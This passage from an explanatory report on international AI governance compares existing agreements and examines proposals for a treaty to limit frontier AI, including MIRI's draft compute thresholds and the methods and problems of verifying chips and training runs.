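| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 signatories, politically | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Common tests, shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts | At least six countries and about ten companies, voluntarily | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Nothing |
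| International AI Safety Report | A regular review of the evidence | Nobody | Outside reviewers | Does not apply |
| Network of institutes | Joint tests and better methods | Ten founding members, voluntarily | The institutes compare results | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it (none by the end of 2025) | National oversight and reports to a conference of the parties | Remedies under national law |
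| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Developers that offer models in the EU | The European Commission | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal from the EU market |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development and governance | 29 founding members | No published system | No published penalty |

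## Proposals for a binding treaty and how compliance could be checked

None of these arrangements lets inspectors from one country into another country's data centres. A binding agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need that, because neither Washington nor Beijing would take the other's word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to write one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for its view that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. People with other concerns also want arms control for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a new détente built on it, though he sees little sign of an American-Chinese agreement.

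### How inspectors check nuclear agreements

Most of these proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, but promise to negotiate disarmament and not to help anyone else get them. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, provided they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes into bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

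A country first declares its nuclear facilities and the uranium and plutonium in each. It then keeps accounts of this material, and inspectors compare them with what they find. A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg should have 210 kg left. If inspectors measure 209 kg, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error, and it is well short of the 8 kg or so that the IAEA assumes a first bomb would take. But in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also seals containers and films storage areas. Scher and colleagues report that it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world.

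Until the 1990s, IAEA nuclear inspectors looked mainly at what a country had declared. Iraq took advantage of this to run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it.

The best example of successful checking is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for about two decades under this treaty and a later one, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. Neither side had to see the other's production lines. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles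 by 1991. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a new banned missile, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

North Korea is the clearest failure. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused the special inspection the agency demanded, left the NPT in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have not made it disarm. The inspectors had noticed the cheating about 14 years before the test, but the other members had no response that was both effective and safe.

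### What carries over to AI

Very few organisations can make AI chips, as with enriched uranium, and this is useful for checking compliance. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The largest data centres are also easy to see, as Epoch AI's satellite study of Horinger showed.

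Other features of AI have no nuclear counterpart. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium. The chips that train a dangerous model also run chatbots and analyse medical scans, whereas plutonium has few civilian uses. The computing needed for a given level of AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University in Sweden, points out that inspection rules written in 1997 for chemical weapons still largely work, but rules for AI would need continuous revision. It recommends creating a new inspectorate instead of giving the IAEA extra duties.

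The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI treaty, by contrast, would have to begin with the two strongest countries, so in that respect the 1987 missile treaty is a better model than the NPT.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the computing that goes into training:

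- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run.
- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may give a model that existed before the treaty more than 10²³ operations of further training.

The top limit is below what some companies were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

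The draft would also control chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, halt production wherever they could not track it, and normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

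Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, so either country could veto its decisions. If one country suspected another of hiding a site, the council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The veto is a serious weakness here, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that no member has ever asked for one. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by relying heavily on each country's own spies and satellites, and using the veto would itself look suspicious.

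Each country would punish its own offenders. If a government broke the rules, the council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions," which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to treat these as aggression.

Leaving the draft treaty would be harder than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. A country that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be unlikely to agree to this, so under the draft it would remain a target for Protective Actions.

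Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training in their draft because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. They warned that a treaty would also have to control the use of models once AI could substantially automate its own development. Their assumption about existing models is now out of date, since models write most of the major AI companies' code. Negotiators starting today would have to decide how inspectors could check what existing models are working on, which is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

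### The arithmetic of a compute limit

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% efficiency is a reasonable assumption. At that rate it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400), and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long the run would take with different numbers of chips.

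| Chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 chips would take two years rather than five, because they assume 50% efficiency and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast.

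The table shows why a treaty needs to limit both training runs and unmonitored clusters. If it limited only training runs, someone with 10,000 unmonitored chips could break the rule in a few days, before anyone had a reason to investigate. Owners of declared data centres could train any model if the treaty limited only unmonitored clusters. With both limits, inspectors are present at large clusters, and a prohibited training run on a small cluster takes years, which gives others time to detect it.

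Better algorithms shorten that time. Past progress has cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips five years today would take them about 20 months after one year of progress, 67 days after three and a week after five. To keep the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. A single invention can bring a larger gain than a year of typical progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The estimate of yearly progress predates AI writing much of the code at AI companies, so it may now be too low.

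This is why MIRI's draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is its most intrusive provision. The ban covers research into training over slow connections, because a violator could use such methods to link many small groups of chips over the internet. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. Those models were far smaller than frontier models, but a limit on the size of each cluster will become less effective as the technique improves.

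### A milder treaty and the Sanders bill

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed much higher limits. In Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and could not use more than 10²⁷. They also could not exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so companies would give up far less.

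High limits are also easier to check, because a project with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Without a ban on research, that advantage would not last, because progress would reduce the number of chips needed. A dangerous ability that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 after two years of ordinary progress and 3,700 after three. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's proposal includes no on-site inspectors and no method for finding hidden chips. It might work between countries that mostly trust each other, but it is poorly suited to the United States and China.

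Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require federal approval for advanced systems after that, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as a forced and permanent dissolution.

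The bill would bind people and companies under American law, and it directs the government to seek agreements with other countries. Since Chinese companies are only months behind, those agreements would matter more than the ban.

The bill's definition of superintelligence also needs work. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale. The summary gives no compute limit, and regulators can test a model's abilities only once it exists. The pause and the approval process would help with that problem. A few employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled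 Congress.

### Methods of verification

Checking a compute limit requires tracking new chips, finding undeclared old ones, and monitoring how known ones are used. The table lists the main methods. Its ratings for hardware, power monitoring and inspections follow Ansari, who assessed 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheat might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing after manufacture | Smuggling, false records, chips sold before the registry began | Near-term |
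| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared site | Keeping chips offline, faking their replies | Near-term in software |
| Meters and off-switches on chips | Too much computing, or use without a licence | Physical tampering, older chips without the feature | Needs years of research |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites | Works now for large sites |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady electricity use | Private generators, sites beside other heavy users | Works now, but only roughly |
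| Inspectors | Undeclared chips or activity at a known site | Delaying access, using a site nobody knows about | Ready now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Intimidation, very small teams | Possible now, but needs legal protection |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km away, because light covers 600 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

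Undeclared chips are the hardest part of checking compliance. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s because it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs unusually large cooling equipment for such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide its chips might conceal a site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 of them. With 10,000, it could reach MIRI's training limit in three days.

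Sales records help somewhat. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. That is a reason to start a registry soon, even without a treaty, since each untracked chip sold is another that inspectors would later have to find.

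At a known site, inspectors need to distinguish training a model from running one. Software has done this with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but only when nobody was trying to deceive it. Even at that accuracy, if 1,000 data centres obeyed the rules and the software misjudged 5% of them, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) examines the harder case in which operators try to deceive the software. Another approach looks for the pulse in power use that occurs during training, when thousands of chips repeat the same steps together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a power meter at the site could detect that pulse. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods cautions that indirect signals like these are hard to make reliable against an operator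 determined to cheat.

A stronger method is to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores only a short digital fingerprint of the traffic, so the inspector learns nothing about its content. The owner must later show that the declared work would produce the same fingerprints, and inspectors can rerun a random sample of that work. If a cheat has to disguise 500 pieces of a forbidden training run and inspectors rerun one piece in a hundred, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The method does not cover undeclared clusters.

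Chips that measured their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use. The rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. In decades of arms control, Americans and Russians never agreed on a chip design, because each feared the other's spies had tampered with it. Human inspectors could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that they begin by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

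A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a new algorithm can be a few pages of text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible methods. Scher and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because few people are involved, about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Their draft would have inspectors interview researchers and would offer whistleblowers asylum. These measures could expose a large project, but a handful of loyal scientists in a closed country could probably keep their work secret.

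The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for known sites, but governments have barely begun. The American agency that enforces chip export controls was still struggling with a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

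Even with better technology, governments would have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered about three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scharre and Depp point out that these numbers were political judgements rather than figures from experts in detecting explosions. An American president who fears losing the AI race to China might reject a system that catches 95% of violations, while one who fears losing control of AI might accept it.

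### Objections to a treaty

One objection to inspections is that inspectors in a data centre might steal a model or learn military secrets. MIRI's draft has inspectors view code under supervision, forbids them to take data away, and allows more limited physical access at sensitive sites. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let a country prove something about its data without revealing the data. These safeguards work better for commercial sites than for military ones, because a government that wanted to cheat would put its secret project in a military data centre with light inspection. Cryptographic proofs are also still too slow for the largest training runs.

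Others worry about who would control the system. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China power over everyone else's AI, and it requires governments to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a worse concentration of power. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it offers little to a country like India, which would have to accept rules that the United States and China could change without its consent. Ansari mentions proposals to spread control over remote off-switches among several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

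Enforcement against a nuclear power is the hardest problem. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a Chinese, Russian or American data centre could start a nuclear war, whatever the attacked country had promised about Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues think the threat is necessary for deterrence and hope it is never carried out. They also mention less violent options, such as switches that would let each power disable the other's chips.

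In practice, the main penalty a nuclear power would face is rivals cutting off its chips and resuming their own development. That can deter cheating only if the rivals find out early. The draft gives a suspected country five days to explain itself, but 10,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in less time than that. The low limit still gives other countries some time to respond, because a run 100 times larger would take the same chips about 290 days. With Aguirre's higher limits, a violation might be much closer to the danger.

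A long halt would also lead to more deaths if more capable AI could have helped to cure diseases. The draft would preserve today's models and allow narrow medical systems, but it would forgo discoveries that only a more capable general model could make. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably refuse a halt of several decades, but might still support a chip registry, which would cost little and make a stricter treaty possible later.
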